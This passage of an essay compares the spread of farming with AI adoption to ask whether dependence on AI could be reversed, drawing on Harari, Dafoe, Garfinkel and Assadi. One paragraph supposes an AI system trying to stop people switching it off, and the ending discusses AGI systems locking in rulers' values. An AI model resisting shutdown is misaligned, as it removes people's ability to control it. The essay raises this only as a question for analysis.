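Graeber and Wengrow take much the same view of the past. Protean's *Primordial Freedoms* (2022), an interview with Wengrow, introduces their book as an attack on histories that make today's arrangements look like the natural result of a single line of development. Their objection would also apply to anyone who presents AI as the next stage after farming and industry. It gives good reason to distrust claims that AI must take over, but it doesn't show that people could give AI up once they relied on it.

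### Seven differences between crops and AI

| Feature | Farming | AI | Is AI easier or harder to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often thousands of years | Years or decades | Harder |
| Somewhere to withdraw to | Wild land, until farmers filled it | Work without AI, mostly in the same markets | Easier now, harder if rivals keep AI |
| Independent trials | Perhaps 11 or more | A few companies and countries | Easier to stop by agreement, but errors spread further |
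| Old skills | Many farmers still hunted and gathered | Most working adults learned their jobs without AI | Easier for now |
| Dependence of the population | Far more people than wild food could feed | Few lives depend on AI so far | Easier for now |
| Pressure from rivals | Built up over centuries | Can build up in years, though laws can limit it | Probably harder |
| Action by the technology itself | None | AI systems can make decisions | Harder |

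It is fairly clear that AI would change societies faster than farming did. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares four technological revolutions of the past fifty years and calls the speed of AI's adoption unprecedented. Harari told an audience in 2023 that people are very adaptable but "we don't have time to adapt" (Fortune, 2023). Garfinkel's historical survey gives some reason to doubt that AI's effects will come so quickly, because technologies with many uses have typically changed societies very gradually. But even a change that was slow by industrial standards would be fast compared with the Neolithic turn to farming.

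In the earlier invented example of communities drifting into farming, the average community took 100 steps of a century each to commit, and went back to foraging four times on the way. If each step took a month instead, the average community would commit in just over eight years. A parliament that needed two years to pass a law would act after 24 steps, which took 2,400 years in the farming version. Reversals would be just as common, but people would have far less time to learn from them.

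AI's rapid spread also makes it easier to turn back, because most adults today remember working without chatbots. Harari argued that early farmers kept farming partly because nobody remembered another way of living. This advantage will fade as today's adults retire, and perhaps sooner. Azzopardi and Roegiest cite early studies in which habitual users of AI retained less knowledge.

Going back to an old way of working also requires the resources it relied on, just as going back to foraging required wild food. Someone who returns to searching the web needs good pages to find. If readers get their answers from chatbots, fewer people may write such pages, and AI-generated text may crowd out those that remain. Early farmers who had hunted out the local deer had a similar problem.

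The largest barrier to leaving farming was a population too big for wild food to support, and AI has not yet created a similar barrier. The nearest parallel is electricity, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think people could not give up without catastrophic loss of life. AI could reach that point if hospitals, food supply and power grids came to depend on it. As with crops, the difficulty of giving up AI rises steeply with the share of work it does. If AI did 90% of an organisation's work, the staff would have to do ten times as much without it.

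Having few independent trials makes AI lock-in less likely in some ways and more likely in others. The world was very unlikely to give up farming, because people in every centre where it began would have had to stop. If only two countries could build the most advanced AI, and each independently had an even chance of stopping, the chance that both would stop would be 1 in 4. An agreement between them could make that chance much higher. But a finished model is easier to copy than a bag of seed, so people who kept copies of existing models could continue using them. A connected economy also leaves fewer places where people could try doing without AI, and fewer chances to learn from one country's mistake before others repeat it.

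### Rivals at the door

Pressure from rivals is harder to judge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, the director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, accepts that technology only opens a door to new ways of living, but adds that military and economic competition "forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a technology, others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

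Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. The policy lasted about 200 years. In 1853 American steamships arrived with cannon that Japan could not match, and Japan began to modernise after about 15 years of upheaval. Dafoe exaggerates when he says Japan lost the technology, since villagers went on using matchlock guns to hunt and to scare animals off their crops. But Japan did fall far behind in weapons while the sea protected it, much as distance protected the Moriori.

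A company that gives up AI has no barrier like the sea to protect it, because its customers can switch to a rival the same day. A country has more protection because it can ban a use of AI at home, tax it or keep out foreign services, but it would still face foreign armies that used AI. People today can also negotiate with distant rivals, which foragers could not do. So whether rivals that use AI are harder to escape than farming neighbours were depends on how well governments cooperate and how much of an advantage AI gives those who keep it.

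The final difference, that the technology itself may act, has no parallel in farming. Wheat could not persuade anyone to sow it, copy itself to another valley or detect that a village planned to stop growing it. AI systems already carry out long tasks without someone approving each step, so Harari is right that they are more than tools. But his examples are of systems making decisions, and a system can decide where to send a drone without trying to prevent anyone from switching it off. If an AI system did try to prevent this, and was capable enough to succeed, farming would be a very poor guide to whether people could stop using AI.

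### Could people keep AI as a garden?

The best argument that the farming record weakens lock-in claims is that people can adopt something without committing to it. People in eastern North America grew crops for some 4,000 years while still getting much of their food from the wild. Partial use of AI could last too, if people kept doing much of the work themselves and stayed in practice. They could then drop a system that turned out badly, just as a gardener who still gathers nuts can survive a failed harvest.

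Harari's own advice is close to this. He wants people to use existing AI systems in fields such as medicine and transport without racing to superintelligence, and he does not want to stop or pause AI development altogether. Such lasting partial use would be hard to maintain if small improvements led to dependence, as they do in his story about wheat. The archaeological evidence against that story makes his advice on AI more plausible.

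Early choices about a technology may not usually be binding, either. Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate path dependence, because some technologies win on their costs and benefits regardless of what people invested in first. If AI lasts for that reason, many people may prefer it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, could find few examples of decisions that had stayed locked in for centuries, apart from some about major religions. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely "anytime soon", even if progress was rapid. AI has advanced a great deal since 2018, so his judgement about timing now carries less weight than his point about history.

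Garfinkel also doubted that people living through the agricultural or industrial revolution could have done much to improve the distant future. But farming became nearly impossible for the world as a whole to undo, even though perhaps nobody ever faced a single decision that would have prevented it. A lack of past decisions with lasting effects is therefore weak evidence against lasting changes.

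### Early freedom and the later result

The opposing case starts from the fact that early cultivators were often free to stop, yet farming still took over nearly everywhere, as the slow-trap argument predicts. People today may be free to stop using AI, just as a gardener in 9000 BC was free to stop sowing, but we could infer little from that about whether their grandchildren could stop.

The largest retreats from farming also offer little encouragement. Farmland in the Americas returned to wilderness because vast numbers of people had died, and Britain's move away from cereals probably came with a steep fall in population. A society could likewise stop using AI because a war had cut off its supply of chips. AI would then be reversible in the sense that people had stopped using it, but few people would consider this an escape from lock-in.

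Assadi gives a way to estimate how likely competition is to decide the future. He names three things that could each prevent such an "evolutionary" future: a world government, strong coordination between states or other groups, and defences good enough for a place to ignore its rivals. Suppose competition is certain to decide the future if none of them appears. If each has a 50% chance of appearing when the ones before it have not, the chance that competition decides the future is at least 1 in 8. To lower that minimum to 5%, each would need about a 63% chance.

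These odds are invented, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. He also concedes that modern societies keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks it is generally safer and would make them more competitive. But he suspects this freedom may be temporary. People in rich countries live far enough above subsistence to have room for such choices, and technology has changed too fast for competition to eliminate inefficient practices. If growth stopped and populations caught up with resources, societies that refused a useful technology might lose out as foragers did.

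The farming record seems more useful for judging AI lock-in in particular schools, firms and professions than in the world as a whole. A hospital could use AI to read scans for decades and still keep doctors who can read them unaided. But the mixed economies of North America are little help in judging whether every country could hold back from a more powerful system that gave one of them a military advantage.

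### Are people refusing AI now?

Some large school districts have blocked students' use of chatbots. For students who were already using AI in class, this is a small reversal. They can still use chatbots at home, and the ban will only have been a delay if the district later lifts it. The bans may matter more for the skills they preserve. Britain's farmers could give up cereals partly because they had never stopped gathering hazelnuts. Children who learn to write and calculate without AI would give a society a similar fallback, whether or not the adults around them keep those skills.

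Some communities have also opposed data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. These refusals are mostly local exceptions, because people who reject a data center can still use AI that runs elsewhere, and the company can build in another place. Local opposition would cause a real delay if so many places refused that companies ran short of sites. That shortage would hold back the technology, whereas the spread of farming left foragers without land and so held back people who wanted to leave farming.

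The number of businesses that use AI does not show how many could give it up, just as the number of villages with some wheat does not show how many depended on it. A firm that uses AI to tidy its emails would count the same as one that has dismissed everyone who could do the work without it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask what share of the work AI does and how long the firm could manage without AI.

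None of this shows committed users giving up AI. The school bans come closest, but schools that teach without chatbots don't lose their pupils to a rival within a year. A much better parallel to the Cheyenne would be a software company that had rebuilt its work around AI, then dropped it and survived against competitors that kept it.

### How far the record reaches

The farming record bears most directly on the argument that people will come to depend on AI. It counts against the claim that early use is enough to create dependence, because people combined crops with wild food for thousands of years. But it supports the claim that dependence is hard to reverse once it exists, since peoples who had come to rely on crops rarely gave them up except in small groups or after some disaster. Someone who fears dependence on AI should therefore worry more about how much work people can no longer do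 without it than about how many people use it.

The farming record is a weaker guide to gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop needing people. Farming does show that competition can produce a world nobody planned. But medieval nobles who took the harvest still needed peasants to grow it, and those peasants could sometimes run away or revolt. No farming society had rulers who could do without nearly everyone's labour. Dependence also doesn't always bring loss of control. The people of Çatalhöyük relied on their crops but seem to have had no central authority.

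The history of farming provides little evidence about whether AI could lock in false beliefs. The people of Çatalhöyük celebrated hunting in their art for a thousand years while living mainly on domesticated food, so a change in how people live does not quickly determine what they value. But no Neolithic village relied on a source of advice that millions of other people also used. Azzopardi and Roegiest fear that chatbots will reflect each user's existing views, which would leave people with many different false beliefs. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, everyone converges on the same false belief. The spread of crops doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

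The farming record is least useful for judging whether rulers could use AI to make their values permanent. Values have changed in every farming society, partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi, like Finnveden and colleagues, thinks AGI systems could avoid this, since they need not age and people could undo any drift in their goals. If that worked, it would remove a cause of change present throughout the farming record. This could benefit people other than tyrants, since a society with such systems might be able to keep a promise to do without a dangerous technology for centuries, which no band of foragers could do once farmers had taken the land around it.
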